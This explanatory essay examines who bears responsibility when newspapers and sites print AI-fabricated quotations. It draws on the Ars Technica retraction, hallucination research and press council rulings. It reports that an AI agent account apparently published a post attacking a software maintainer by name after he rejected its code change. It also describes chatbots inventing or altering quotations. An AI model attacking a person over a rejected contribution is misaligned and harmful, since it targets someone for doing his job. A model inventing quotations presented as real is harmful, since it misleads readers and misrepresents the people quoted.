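# Who is responsible when a human publisher prints an AI fabrication

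## How an invented quotation reaches print, and what "responsible" can mean

Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes invent quotations, experts and events. People usually call these hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact when nobody asked for a falsehood. Newspapers, magazines and book publishers have printed some of these fabrications under human names, and an argument over who is responsible usually follows. "Responsible" can describe whoever caused the falsehood, whoever deserves blame for it, whoever has to answer for it in public, or whoever has to pay.

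A February 2026 episode at the technology site Ars Technica is unusually well documented because the reporter, the editor-in-chief and the misquoted man all gave accounts within days.

### The Ars Technica case

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. That month he turned down a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun. He believed the account was an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks online with little supervision. A post attacking Shambaugh by name then appeared on the account's website. He described the experience on his blog, and the press reported on it.

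The story in Ars Technica, which Condé Nast owns, was by Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, and Kyle Orland, its senior gaming editor. Edwards later explained his part in a statement that appears in Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*. He had been ill with COVID all week, and on Friday 13 February he was working from bed with a fever, adding material from Shambaugh's new post to the previous day's draft. He tried to extract verbatim passages for his outline with an experimental tool built on Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant. He said the tool refused on content-policy grounds because the post described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with "a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words rather than his actual words". He did not check his notes against the blog before using them. He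 added that Orland had no role in the error and had trusted him to supply accurate quotations.

The article went up at 2:40 p.m. Eastern time and came down at 4:22 p.m., according to the retraction notice that MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* (2026) reproduces. By then readers had begun to notice that it quoted sentences that weren't in the post it linked to. Edwards said he was too sick to fix the piece, so he asked his boss to pull it once he realised what had happened.

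Nobody at Ars Technica had contacted Shambaugh, the man it was quoting. His follow-up post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces one invented sentence, which began "AI agents can research individuals, generate personalized narratives". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* includes another, a prediction that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". Neither is absurd, and the first is close to Shambaugh's real views. He wrote in the same post that one person with a hundred agents could gather information, add fake details and harm thousands. The invented sentences presumably got through partly because they sounded like him.

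On Sunday 15 February the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, published a note that confirmed "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" and called them a serious failure of the site's standards. He apologised to readers and to Shambaugh, said that a review of recent work had turned up nothing else, and restated the house rule: no AI-generated material unless the site labels it clearly and presents it for demonstration. Edwards posted his statement the same day, explaining that management had told him to wait. (TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) has the article coming down two days after publication, which looks like a confusion with the date of Fisher's note.)

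The retraction notice also caused trouble, because the only reason it gave was that the story "did not meet our standards". Some people had already concluded that the story about the agent was false, so Shambaugh asked the site to restore the text and state the specific fault, in the *Forensics and More Fallout* instalment of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

On 27 February the site's creative director, Aurich Lawson, closed the readers' comment thread. He wrote that the review was complete, promised a public guide to how the site uses AI, and declined to discuss personnel. A day later Edwards's staff page described him in the past tense. Dupré, in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, confirmed that the site had fired him.

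### Why a model produces quotations that nobody said

Accounts differ on how the false sentences arose. Shambaugh's blog blocks AI crawlers, and his first guess was that a chatbot had failed to open the page and made something up. Techdirt (2026) also attributes the first tool's failure to the block. Edwards, who was there, said he pasted the text into ChatGPT, so the real words were in its prompt. His account also fits Shambaugh's later observation that chatbots often broke off when he asked them to research the affair. A model that cannot access a text makes somewhat different errors from one that is rewording it.

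When a model without access to the source makes errors, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces them to the first stage of training, in which the model learns from a vast body of text which strings of words are likely. Spelling mistakes fade as models improve because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern the model could learn. The paper links writing to the simpler task of sorting valid statements from plausible errors, and proves that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate at that task. Where truths and falsehoods look alike, a model will therefore produce falsehoods even if its training text contains no mistakes. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, one should expect the model, at this stage, to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Exact quotations present a similar problem.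 A model can learn how software maintainers tend to write, but that pattern does not determine which sentence a particular maintainer wrote last week.

Later training could teach a model to decline when it lacks the answer. But developers mostly grade models on the share of questions they get right, so declining scores no better than a wrong answer, while a guess sometimes earns a point. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on the same set of factual questions. The older o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, with 24 percent right, 75 percent wrong and 1 percent declined. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined to answer the other 52 percent.

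Edwards's case belongs with the rewording errors. Having the right material in the prompt helps, but a model can still get it wrong. Kalai and colleagues report that a leading model, asked to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Summaries are especially risky because they consist of new sentences. If the model writes those sentences in the source's voice, adding quotation marks turns a fair paraphrase into a fabricated quotation.

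It is unclear who supplied the quotation marks at Ars Technica. ChatGPT may have presented its own sentences as Shambaugh's, which would be a hallucination in the full sense, or it may have offered a paraphrase as a paraphrase, which Edwards, feverish at the time, took for a transcript. Edwards spoke of "AI hallucination" and Fisher blamed the tool for generating the quotations, but Edwards's more detailed account, that he "inadvertently ended up with" a paraphrase, fits either possibility. The difference matters a good deal to anyone who wants to assign part of the fault to OpenAI.

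In 2024 and 2025, AI assistants commonly misquoted sources they were given or linked to. When the BBC gave four assistants access to its website for a test in December 2024, 13 percent of the quotations they drew from BBC articles were altered or absent from the source, as Nieman Lab reported. The share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51 to 37 percent by the next round of testing, according to heise online's *European Broadcasting Union*. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, distinguishes quotations that an assistant invented from those it altered. Perplexity invented statements from a trade union and Birmingham City Council about a strike by refuse collectors, neither of which appeared in the cited sources. ChatGPT altered Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau's words from "It's a very stupid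 thing to do" to "stupid trade war."

An altered quotation may be harder for an editor to spot than a wholly invented one, since part of it will turn up in a search. Both kinds reached print in Wyoming in 2024, in stories by Aaron Pelczar, a reporter at the *Cody Enterprise*. Fortune (2024) reports that one story carried an entirely invented quotation attributed to the state's governor, and that another apparently joined an invented half to a genuine half from a news release.

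Invented quotations are no longer inevitable, at least when someone asks a model for exact words. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) told fourteen models to answer clinical questions and back each claim with a verbatim quotation from medical guidelines in the prompt. A program then searched the guidelines for each quotation, allowing for small formatting differences and marked omissions. Every quotation from claude-opus-5 passed, as did 69 percent of those from the smaller claude-haiku-4.5. Edwards's exchange with ChatGPT was very different, since by his account he had asked it about a refusal and had not asked for quotations. Still, the result means that a toolmaker or a newsroom can buy access to a model that copies reliably, and can check its quotations by machine at almost no cost.

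Exact copying does not prevent other errors. In the same test, the quotations from claude-opus-5 fully supported only 37 percent of the claims they accompanied. Most of the others supported only part of the claim. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) describes answers that cite a suitable source but drop a crucial qualifier or reverse the source's meaning.

### The parties along the way

Up to seven parties stand between the model and the reader. One company or person can fill several of these roles, and not every story involves all of them.

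| Party | At Ars Technica | What it could know | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, which builds the model | OpenAI; Anthropic for the tool that refused | How often its models invent things in tests, but nothing about this article | Train models to decline, warn users, build in exact-match checks |
| Deployer, which puts the model to use | OpenAI as operator of ChatGPT; Edwards, who brought it into his reporting | What the output was for (Edwards only) | Choose a tool that suits the job |
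| Writer | Edwards and Orland | Edwards knew that a chatbot had handled the text | Compare each quotation with the blog; tell the co-author |
| Editor | Whoever passed the draft | That it quoted a public web page | Open the page and search for the words |
| Syndicator, which supplies copy to many titles | None reported | Who wrote the copy, and on what terms | Check once on behalf of every client; send out corrections |
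| Publisher | Ars Technica and its owner | Its own rules, staffing and deadlines | Require a check of quotations before publication; retract |
| Distributor, such as a search engine or social network | Sites that linked to or stored the story | Usually nothing before a complaint | Remove or label copies |

OpenAI could say a great deal about how often its models err, but nothing about whether two particular sentences in one article were accurate. Edwards and his editors had no error rates to hand, but they could have checked the quotations against Shambaugh's post in minutes, since, as Aftermath points out, it was a couple of pages of plain English. Comparing quotations with their source is a pre-publication check. It differs from an ordinary edit for sense and style, which would not catch invented sentences as smooth as these.

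An invented quotation is no longer easy to correct once the story reaches distributors. The retracted article can still be read in a web archive that both Aftermath and Shambaugh linked to.

### Four senses of "responsible"

Causing is the broadest of the four meanings. The false sentences reached readers because ChatGPT produced them, Edwards carried them into his notes, and the site published a draft whose quotations nobody had compared with the blog. By his own account, his fever was a cause too. The OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental body's AI incident monitor, classes the affair as an AI incident because AI tools helped produce the fabrications. (The entry's summary is itself AI-generated.) That is a fair statement about cause, but something can be a cause without being at fault, as with the fever,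 so it does not follow that OpenAI did anything wrong.

A party is to blame only if it could have known better and acted otherwise. Edwards took all the blame, calling the lapse "no one's fault but my own". His job makes the lapse worse, since few ChatGPT users can have known its weaknesses as well as a senior AI reporter, but his illness makes it more forgivable. Orland said of his own part that he abides by the house rule "to the best of my knowledge at the time a story is published". The two men do differ in what they knew, though trusting a colleague who is writing with a fever carries some risk.

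Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes* spreads the blame further, arguing that several parts of the reporting process must have failed for the sentences to escape any fact-checking. It adds that Fisher's note described no steps to prevent a repeat. This seems right, because a ban on AI-generated material does not help an editor who cannot tell that a sentence is AI-generated, and Edwards evidently did not know it himself. OpenAI had written five months earlier that "ChatGPT also hallucinates", so it knowingly offered a product that invents things, but it also told its users so. On these facts its share of the blame looks small, and smaller still if what ChatGPT gave Edwards was an honest paraphrase.

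Fisher apologised on behalf of Ars Technica for sentences he had not written, before Edwards had said anything. This is editorial responsibility, a publication's duty to answer for everything it prints, and press councils apply it whatever tool the publication used. Reporters on the story made the same assumption. 404 Media sought comment from Ars Technica, and Dupré contacted the site, Condé Nast and Edwards; neither mentions asking OpenAI. Shambaugh thought the arrangement had worked. More than 1,300 people commented on the site's statement, and they knew whom to be angry with, but nobody could yet trace the agent that had attacked him to an owner.

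Perhaps no one was legally liable. The reports mention no lawsuit, and Shambaugh had no obvious grounds for one. Defamation law covers false statements that damage a reputation, and the invented quotations made him sound thoughtful and worried about AI agents. If ChatGPT had instead invented a quotation in which he accused a named programmer of fraud, the publisher would have faced a serious claim, even if everyone involved had behaved exactly as they did.

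So in this one case, OpenAI's model is part of the cause, most of the blame belongs to Edwards and some to his employer's procedures, Fisher made the public apology, and quite possibly nobody owes any money.

### Three routes into print

Ars Technica's fabrication got into print because a member of staff chose an AI tool and used it on the publication's work. The publication can set rules for such use, train staff, supply better tools and review their work afterwards. MediaPost concluded from the case that AI can leave editors and publishers "victimized", which is too kind to an organisation whose own reporter used the chatbot. The fabrications in the Wyoming stories also came from a newsroom's own use of AI, although the governor's office learned of its invented quotations only when an outside reporter telephoned.

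A second route is a contributor's undisclosed use of AI. A freelance writer or an outside supplier delivers copy as their own work, and the editor sees neither the prompts nor the notes. The publisher has less control and depends on what its contracts require and what the contributor admits. It can still compare quotations with their sources, since that check does not depend on the contributor being honest about using AI.

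The remaining route is deception by a fake contributor or expert. Somebody invents a journalist with a portfolio, or a psychologist, and uses a model to write the pitches, articles or replies. The newsroom is then partly a victim, and the deceiver carries most of the blame, but readers will still expect the publication to explain what happened. Writing to the expert to confirm a quotation is not enough, because whoever invented the expert may well reply and confirm it. The editor also has to establish that the person exists, for instance by calling the university or clinic where they say they work.

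## Press councils: the publication answers whatever tool it used

In many countries, a reader who suspects that a newspaper has printed a fabrication can complain to a press council. Publishers and journalists set up most of these councils, which decide whether a publication broke a written code of conduct and, if so, what it must publish about the breach. They leave compensation to the courts. The councils hold the publication responsible for the text, whether it came from a staff reporter, a freelancer or a chatbot.

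### What the codes require

The German Press Council, or Presserat, added two sentences to the preamble of its code on 18 September 2024. Under them, anyone who commits to the code bears ethical responsibility for all editorial contributions, however they came about, including artificially generated content. The wording appears in the Presserat's *Redaktionen auch für KI-generierte Inhalte ethisch verantwortlich* (2024).

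Strictly speaking, the second sentence is redundant, since "however they came about" already covers a chatbot, but the council wanted the emphasis. Its managing director, Roman Portack, wrote in the Presserat's *Jahresbericht 2024* that checking facts matters all the more as AI takes over more newsroom work. The *Pressekodex* also makes the preamble part of its ethical norms, so the addition is more than a declaration of intent. Manfred Protze, the council's spokesman, said when he announced the change that it makes no difference to a complaint who produced an article or with what aids, because the newsroom keeps the full duty of care.

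In Britain, IPSO (the Independent Press Standards Organisation) hears complaints against most of the large newspaper and magazine groups. It reached the same view by applying its existing rules. Writing for IPSO in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*, Steigenberger explains that the Editors' Code covers all published content, whatever tools went into it, and that responsibility "always rests with the publisher". She concedes that AI material can be hard to spot but makes no allowance for that. Other bodies have also issued guidance, including South Africa's press council in 2024 and Impress, a smaller British regulator, in 2025.

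### Whether to tell readers

The councils disagree about labels. The Presserat decided in 2024 that AI-written text needs none, for the reason Protze gave. It does require labels on AI pictures, because guideline 2.2 of its code requires publications to mark symbolic illustrations as such, and an unmarked AI picture looks like a record of something real. The council had already used that guideline in December 2023 against the magazine *Lisa*, which had published a special issue of 99 AI-generated pasta recipes with AI-generated pictures of the dishes. According to the Presserat's *Mit KI generierte Bilder müssen gekennzeichnet werden* (2023), *Lisa* misled its readers by leaving the pictures unlabelled. One could make a similar complaint about the recipes, since readers assume that somebody has tried the dish.

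France's council, the CDJM (Conseil de déontologie journalistique et de médiation), is stricter about pictures. Its 2023 recommendation on AI tells journalists not to generate images, sounds or videos realistic enough to mislead, except in stories about such fakes, which should carry a visible notice. Blocman (2025), in *First opinion of the Council for Journalistic Ethics and Mediation*, describes how the council applied this to Jeuxvideo.com, a video-game site. The site had reported on a survey about Generation Z's poor punctuality, joked that it would have driven Apple's co-founder Steve Jobs mad, and added an AI image of Jobs with his face contorted in anger.

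A member of the public complained in March 2025. After an email from the council, the site added the words "Image generated by AI". In opinion 25-024, adopted on 8 July 2025, the council still found a breach of accuracy because many readers never notice a caption or credit. That reasoning would apply equally to a label present from the start. The council rejected a second complaint, about dignity, because showing a dead man angry does not in itself demean him. In Germany, a prominent label from the start might well have been enough.

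A principle of Quebec's press council requires both labelling and human editorial control. IPSO's statement does not require labelling, but Steigenberger says the accuracy clause forbids misleading attribution. A made-up byline could well count as that.

The German position came under pressure in June 2026. DW's *Germany's media rocked by AI scandal* (2026) reports that the Berlin newspaper *Tagesspiegel* suspended the columns of its former editor-in-chief, Stephan-Andreas Casdorff, who admitted using AI to write opinion pieces. Days earlier it had emerged that Mario Voigt, the premier of Thuringia, had also used AI for a guest article in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. Both papers took texts offline. The media researcher Vera Katzenberger told DW that people buy a newspaper partly for particular authors' judgement and might well regard undisclosed AI opinion pieces as deception. The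 Presserat still saw no need for an AI label.

Katzenberger has found a weakness in Protze's reasoning. A council can ignore the tool when judging an invented quotation, which is false whether a person or an AI wrote it. But when a columnist writes "I have come to believe", the sentence is true only if the columnist really did come to believe it. In texts like this, the writer is also telling readers how the article came about, so a council that ignores its origin may miss the only falsehood in it.

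### The author who did not exist

The Presserat's best-known AI case is of this kind. The German edition of Business Insider, which belongs to the publisher Axel Springer, ran a first-person "experience report" by a mother with a toddler, who had found working from home fulfilling but lonely. The article carried an author's name, but an AI had produced it. Some real mothers have surely had the same experience, but the article was false because it presented AI-generated text as one mother's own account.

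The Presserat's *Rügen für Sylt-Video, KI-Bericht und Schleichwerbung* (2026), dated 23 March, reports that the complaints committee found breaches of clauses 1 (truthfulness), 2 (care) and 3 (the duty to correct), and said the case did great damage to the credibility of the media. The sanction was a reprimand, the council's heaviest. At that month's meetings, the council dealt with 136 complaints and issued 19 reprimands, 32 milder "disapprovals" and 36 "notices".

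The council found a breach of clause 3 even though the editors had already deleted the article. Its notice does not explain why, but the likely reason is that deletion does not correct the error for people who read the article and believed it. A silent deletion also hides the error from everyone else. At the same meetings, the council reprimanded Stern.de for failing to correct a misleading story about a tourist turned away at the US border. The site maintained that it had corrected or withdrawn the story, but it had only changed the date, and the council counted that against it.

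The council also did not publicly establish how the text reached Business Insider. TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* reports that Business Insider had removed two freelance essays by a "Margaux Blanchard" because they appeared to be AI-written, but the Presserat draws no connection between those essays and its case. An editor fooled by a fake freelancer deserves much less blame than one who asks a chatbot to invent a mother. Under the preamble, the publication is responsible either way, and the council could reach its decision without telling readers which had happened. TheWrap adds that Business Insider later began to run AI-generated stories under the byline "Business Insider AI News Desk". That byline at least doesn't present a fictitious person as the author, but the publication is still responsible for getting the facts right.

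### The duty to show the checks

The most useful ruling for AI cases concerns an article written without AI. On 25 May 2025 the *Telegraph* published a story on its website about a couple with three children and an income of £345,000. The story said they could no longer afford five holidays because their school fees had risen from £55,000 to £70,000. Ian Fraser, a freelance journalist, could find no trace of the family online, and found that the pictures of them were stock photographs from 2012 and 2014. He and several other people complained to IPSO.

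The paper had taken the article down after seven hours. On 18 June it apologised, said it could not verify the details, and denied the widespread rumour that AI had created the story. The evidence supports the denial. In *Telegraph declines to tell regulator how fake banker story got published*, Tobitt reports that a real journalist wrote the story after a telephone interview arranged by a public relations agent for the financial planning firm Saltus. The interviewee seems to have given a false name.

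The *Telegraph* interviewed nine people for an internal investigation, but it cited confidentiality and refused to tell the regulator, IPSO, how the article had come to appear. IPSO's committee therefore had to rule on the story without knowing its origin. A press council is in roughly the same position when somebody suspects that a chatbot was involved in an article.

IPSO's *02104-25 Fraser v Telegraph.co.uk* (2026) rests on two parts of Clause 1 of the Editors' Code. Part (i) obliges publications to take care over accuracy, in pictures as well as words. The committee held that IPSO expects publications "to demonstrate what steps they have taken not to publish inaccurate information". The *Telegraph* offered no evidence of adequate checks and within hours could not stand by its story. The committee called this a serious failure of care.

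The committee could prove only two errors, the photographs and the gardener's pay (which the paper blamed on a subeditor). But the paper had lost confidence in the whole article, and nobody had produced evidence that the family existed. The committee decided this was enough to treat the article as significantly inaccurate.

Part (ii) requires a publication to correct a significant inaccuracy promptly and prominently. The committee welcomed the paper's apology but found it insufficient because the paper could not tell readers what was wrong with the rest of the story. The paper had failed to check, so it had no accurate information to publish as a correction. IPSO therefore ordered it to publish the ruling.

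Clause 1 mentions only taking care, but the committee also expected a publication to be able to prove that it had. Fraser therefore did not have to show who had invented the banker. By the same reasoning, someone who finds a doubtful quotation in a newspaper need not show that it came from a chatbot, which is hardly ever possible. The newspaper has to produce the recording, notes, email or web page the quotation came from. At Ars Technica, the equivalent check would have been to compare the quotations with Shambaugh's blog, which nobody did.

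German decisions from June 2026 are similar and also don't mention AI. The Presserat's *Rügen für Falschberichterstattung und Schleichwerbung* (2026) includes a reprimand for *Das Neue Blatt*, a magazine that reported a "lightning divorce" between Prince Harry and Meghan. The committee could see no sign of any research. Bild.de and its sister site BZ had claimed that an Afghan couple missed an evacuation flight because they were shopping in the terminal, when the first flight was late and a woman's wheelchair was missing. The two sites said they had relied on official information but did not produce it when the council asked, and the council counted this against them.

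A third site, Berliner-zeitung.de, published an article on 31 December 2025 about a Russian ceasefire offer that dated from 2023. It quoted an army spokesman in almost the same words he had used in 2023, but left out a reference to 6 January that would have shown that the story was old. The BBC's tests found that AI assistants alter quotations in this way, but people evidently make such changes too. The council found serious breaches of truthfulness and care without having to ask what software the newsroom used.

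A British case could have led to a ruling on suspected AI text, but the parties settled it first. In August 2024 the *Hull Daily Mail* website warned homeowners that they could be fined £500 under the "Street Naming and Numbering Regulation 1999" if their house number was not clearly visible. HoldtheFrontPage's *Regional daily website posted guide to non-existent property law* reports that a reader, Ben Munro, complained that no such law existed and said he believed AI had written the passage. The paper admitted that the law did not exist, but said it had found the information online and published it in good faith. After IPSO began to investigate, the paper offered to remove the article and publish a standalone correction. It later agreed to Munro's request that the other titles in its group remove their copies too.

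Because mediation succeeded, IPSO's committee never decided whether the paper had broken the code, and nobody established whether AI was involved. Under the *Telegraph* ruling, "we found it online" would probably fail as a defence, since anyone can look up whether a regulation exists. The two British cases also show why a council would prefer not to base its decision on the tool. Many readers were certain, wrongly, that AI had written the *Telegraph* story. Munro may have been right about the *Mail*, but IPSO could have upheld his complaint without establishing whether AI was involved.

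### Does the argument hold?

None of the councils fully explains the reasoning behind its rule. It seems to be that the publication is responsible because it chose to publish, readers relied on its name, it could have checked, and a tool cannot be held accountable.

The point about choice also holds when a publication is deceived. The *Telegraph* did not know that its interview with a banker was fiction, but it chose to publish his story without establishing who he was. Councils have applied the same reasoning to material that a newsroom had little or no part in producing. The Presserat held the local portal Lokalkompass.de fully responsible for a user's report about a party selection meeting, in which the user failed to mention that he had been a candidate himself. It also rejected *TV Digital* magazine's defence that some health pages in its November issue belonged to another of the publisher's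 brands. If an automated system publishes articles that no editor has seen, somebody still chose to use that system, even if nobody chose any particular sentence.

Readers' reliance on a publication's name is clearest where they cannot check a story themselves. Fraser, a journalist, made good progress with an image search, but only the *Telegraph* could ask its source for proof of identity. A label such as "AI News Desk" might weaken that reliance, because a reader who sees it may expect more mistakes. But it cannot remove it entirely, or a newspaper could print whatever a chatbot produced under a standing warning and owe its readers nothing. The German preamble makes no exception for labelled text, and the French council similarly refused to let a caption excuse a fake picture.

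The claim that the publication can check is the most contestable of the four. Some checks take little effort, such as searching a web page for a quotation or looking up a regulation. Others are slow, and a determined impostor can defeat them. The two parts of Clause 1 deal with this rather well. Suppose a reporter had called the banker's employer, seen his payslips and still fallen for an elaborate fraud. The paper's care would give it a good defence under part (i) but not under part (ii), so it would still have to correct the story. A publication's ability to check therefore affects whether it is at fault, but not whether it must answer for what it printed. The clause does not lower the standard for a newsroom that has cut its staff, and a publication too stretched to check a claim can leave it out.

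The last premise is true, but it rules out only ChatGPT as a party who might answer for the error, not OpenAI. A chatbot can write an apology on request, but it has no standing with readers to lose and cannot put a correction on a newspaper's homepage. The company that built it can explain an error, change the product or pay a bill. Similarly, a telephone cannot answer for a hoax, but that does not settle what the agent who arranged the *Telegraph*'s interview might owe the paper.

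So the argument shows that a publication owes its readers an answer, but not that others owe nothing. Steigenberger's "always rests with the publisher" is right about who has to face the public, but the councils have not argued that the publisher also always deserves the blame or should always bear the cost.

Incentives are another reason to apply the same rule whatever tool was used. If AI counted as an excuse, a newspaper that replaced a reporter with a chatbot would be less accountable than one that kept the reporter. Newspapers would also have an incentive to ask freelancers as few questions as possible about their work.

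### Members, developers, delay and weak sanctions

Press councils can bind only publishers that agree to be bound. The Presserat covers print media and those online media that have signed up, but not broadcasters, as Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *70 Jahre Presserat* (2026) explains. IPSO's authority comes from the publishers who agreed to fund it and accept its decisions, according to Oxford University Press' *Fragmentation of press regulation*. The Press Recognition Panel, which assesses British press regulators against official criteria, criticises that arrangement. Its *Annual Recognition Report* (2025) describes IPSO as a "more forgiving regime" and notes that no national title has joined Impress, the only regulator the panel has approved. Some publishers belong to neither. The United States has no national press council, so Shambaugh could not have taken Ars Technica to one.

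This is a serious gap, and it is widest where AI fabrication is likely to be worst, since a website that exists to mass-produce machine-written articles has little reason to join a council. The codes have some influence beyond the councils. Press Gazette's *Dale Vince wins damages on appeal over unfair Daily Mail headline juxtaposition* describes how British appeal judges relied on the wording of the Editors' Code in finding for Vince, a businessman whose picture the Daily Mail had placed beside a headline about somebody else. They considered it irrelevant that IPSO had rejected his complaint. A post on the media law blog Inforrm (2026) raises the question of whether courts will now hold publishers to a code they never signed. If they do, council membership will matter less.

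No council can summon an AI developer, and none needs to in order to get readers an answer. But a decision that ignores the tool is less useful to others. The Business Insider notice does not name the model or its supplier, and the *Telegraph* did not share its account, so neither decision helps other newsrooms avoid the same accident or gives a developer anything to fix. A council could keep its verdict independent of the tool and still ask which one the newsroom used, then publish the answer. IPSO did ask the *Telegraph* how the story had come about, but it had no way to make the paper reply.

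Complaints procedures are also slow. The *Telegraph* story was online for seven hours. IPSO received Fraser's complaint the next day, 26 May 2025, and closed the case on 12 February 2026, more than eight months later. AI may be making the queue longer. *IPSO notifies Information Commissioner over ‘AI-generated’ Misan Harriman complaints* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that IPSO received nearly 25,000 complaints about coverage of remarks by Harriman, the head of London's Southbank Centre, and suspected that AI had generated many of them. IPSO now warns complainants about hallucinations, after noticing problems in submissions that appeared to come from a chatbot. *70 Jahre Selbstkontrolle* (Grimberg, 2026), an interview with Portack, reports that the Presserat will add a fifth complaints committee in 2027. Portack says the council received more than 2,600 complaints last year.

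Portack's council acts only when somebody complains, which is a particular problem with fabrications. Real people whom a newspaper misquotes have a motive to complain, but an invented mother or banker goes unchallenged until a stranger becomes suspicious. The German code, however, lets anyone complain, whether or not the article concerns them, and IPSO took up Fraser's case although he had no connection with the story.

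Critics usually target the Presserat's sanctions and call it a toothless tiger. The council depends on publications to print the reprimands they receive. A dispute over whether they had to do so stopped its work from 1982 to 1985, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung. Portack says that publications now print over 80 percent of reprimands, and that those slow to do so are mostly small outlets with little experience of the council. He prefers to compare the council to a referee who shows a red card, but a reprimanded publication can keep publishing. The Presserat's *Rügen für Magazin-Cover und unlautere Recherche* from September 2026 records a third reprimand against Bild titles for showing the same two-year-old murder victim without his family's consent.

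In Britain, Prospect's *A crisis at the Jewish Chronicle* (2025) accuses the press regulator IPSO of showing little interest after that newspaper ran fabricated stories, even though the affair had led to a wide-ranging inquiry in Israel. The stories involved a dubious source, and no one has reported that a chatbot was used. If IPSO is slow to pursue fabrications by people, it is unlikely to act faster when AI produces them.

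Publishing a reprimand is a reasonable sanction for a body whose job is to make publications answer in public, provided the public sees it. Mey (2026) argues in *„Digitale Leichen“* that the Presserat's own rules leave online reprimands almost invisible. He opens with a 2023 headline in which Bild.de claimed that thousands of demonstrators in Berlin had shouted "Bomb Israel!" The crowd had actually chanted that Israel was bombing and Germany was paying for it, and Bild later conceded that at most a few dozen people had shouted the words in its headline.

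IPSO gave the *Telegraph* more exact instructions. The paper had to publish the ruling as a standalone article, link to it from the top half of its homepage for 24 hours, and add another link from its earlier apology. The homepage link had to stay up more than three times as long as the story had been online.

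## Writer, editor, supplier or publisher: who is blamed inside the press

A press council can rule against a newspaper without deciding who at the paper was at fault, but the managers have to decide because they must choose whom to suspend, which supplier to drop and what to replace the text with. They usually blame the writer, who usually deserves some of the blame. But editors, suppliers or executives could often have stopped the fabrication fairly easily, and few of them faced any reported consequences.

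### A senior writer whom nobody checked

Peter Vandermeersch edited *De Standaard* in Brussels and *NRC* in Amsterdam, then ran the Irish arm of Mediahuis, the Belgian group that owns *NRC* and the *Irish Independent*. In autumn 2025 he became the group's "Journalism and Society" fellow, a kind of in-house thinker, and started a newsletter about the press. In it he warned readers about invented experts in British newspapers, as Fintan O'Toole recalls in The Irish Times' *Once one of the most influential people in Irish media*.

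In March 2026 a Dutch journalist, Menno van den Bos, looked into Vandermeersch's write-up of a special issue on the future of journalism by the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) and Columbia University's Tow Center. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) reports that the write-up quoted eight people, none of whom appeared anywhere in the project. *NRC* then checked all 53 of Vandermeersch's posts. In 15 of them it found dozens of quotations that were missing from the sources he had cited, and seven of the people quoted confirmed that they had not said the words, according to Democrat Online's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist after admission of using AI material* (2026).

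Vandermeersch replied the same day in *I am admitting my mistake* (2026). He said he had summarised reports with ChatGPT, Perplexity and a Google tool and trusted the summaries. He admitted that he had "wrongly put words into people's mouths" when he should have presented the words as paraphrases, and that some of the quotations reflected his own interpretation.

Emily Bell, a Columbia professor whom he had misquoted, rejected this. He had credited her with the view that journalism's next frontier was "not immersive technology, but immersive understanding". She answered in CJR that this could not be a paraphrase, because there were no original words to paraphrase. She had searched for anything similar she might once have said, and Google's AI summary led her to someone else's speech, which quoted her on another subject.

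Her objection matters because "paraphrase" makes the offence sound like a punctuation mistake. The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026) raises the question of whether the tools invented the quotes or the writer made them from a summary, which also came up at Ars Technica. If Vandermeersch made them himself, he broke a further rule of journalism. He seems to admit to some of both in his statement, and where he put quotation marks around his own interpretation, the chatbot contributed little.

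Some of the posts also ran as articles in Mediahuis newspapers in Ireland. The editors there could have checked his quotations against the reports he was quoting, but he had been their chief executive a few months earlier, and it is hard to question a former boss about his sources. The group's written rules already required direct quotations to match the words spoken, but nobody seems to have had the job of applying those rules to him.

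Vandermeersch also admitted that he had known for months that some quotations were wrong and had corrected nothing. This seems worse than the original carelessness. Enthusiasm for a new tool may explain why he trusted the summaries, but he chose to leave the false quotations online, so the Irish editors did not know they had anything to correct. Mediahuis suspended him temporarily, which he described as a joint decision. Nobody has reported any consequence for the editors.

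A large newsroom can make the same kind of mistake. In 2026 *The New York Times* printed an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as a quotation, according to *AI in journalism*, Press Gazette's running list of such cases (Tobitt, 2026). An error like this is fairly easy to correct, because a politician's real speeches are on record. The Press Gazette entry ends with what appear to be his actual words, an attack on "dirty backroom Liberal deals". A newspaper could not correct the Emily Bell case this way, because she had apparently said nothing on the subject that it could print instead.

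### A supplement that nobody read

On 18 May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* came with a 64-page summer guide called "Heat Index". Its reading list recommended 15 books by well-known authors, and ten of the books did not exist. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* had carried the same guide three days earlier. Beres and Warzel (2025), in *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, found more fabrications in the guide's other articles. One quoted a supposed Cornell food anthropologist who does not work there and probably does not exist. Another quoted a real man as a national park official, though he has never worked for the park service.

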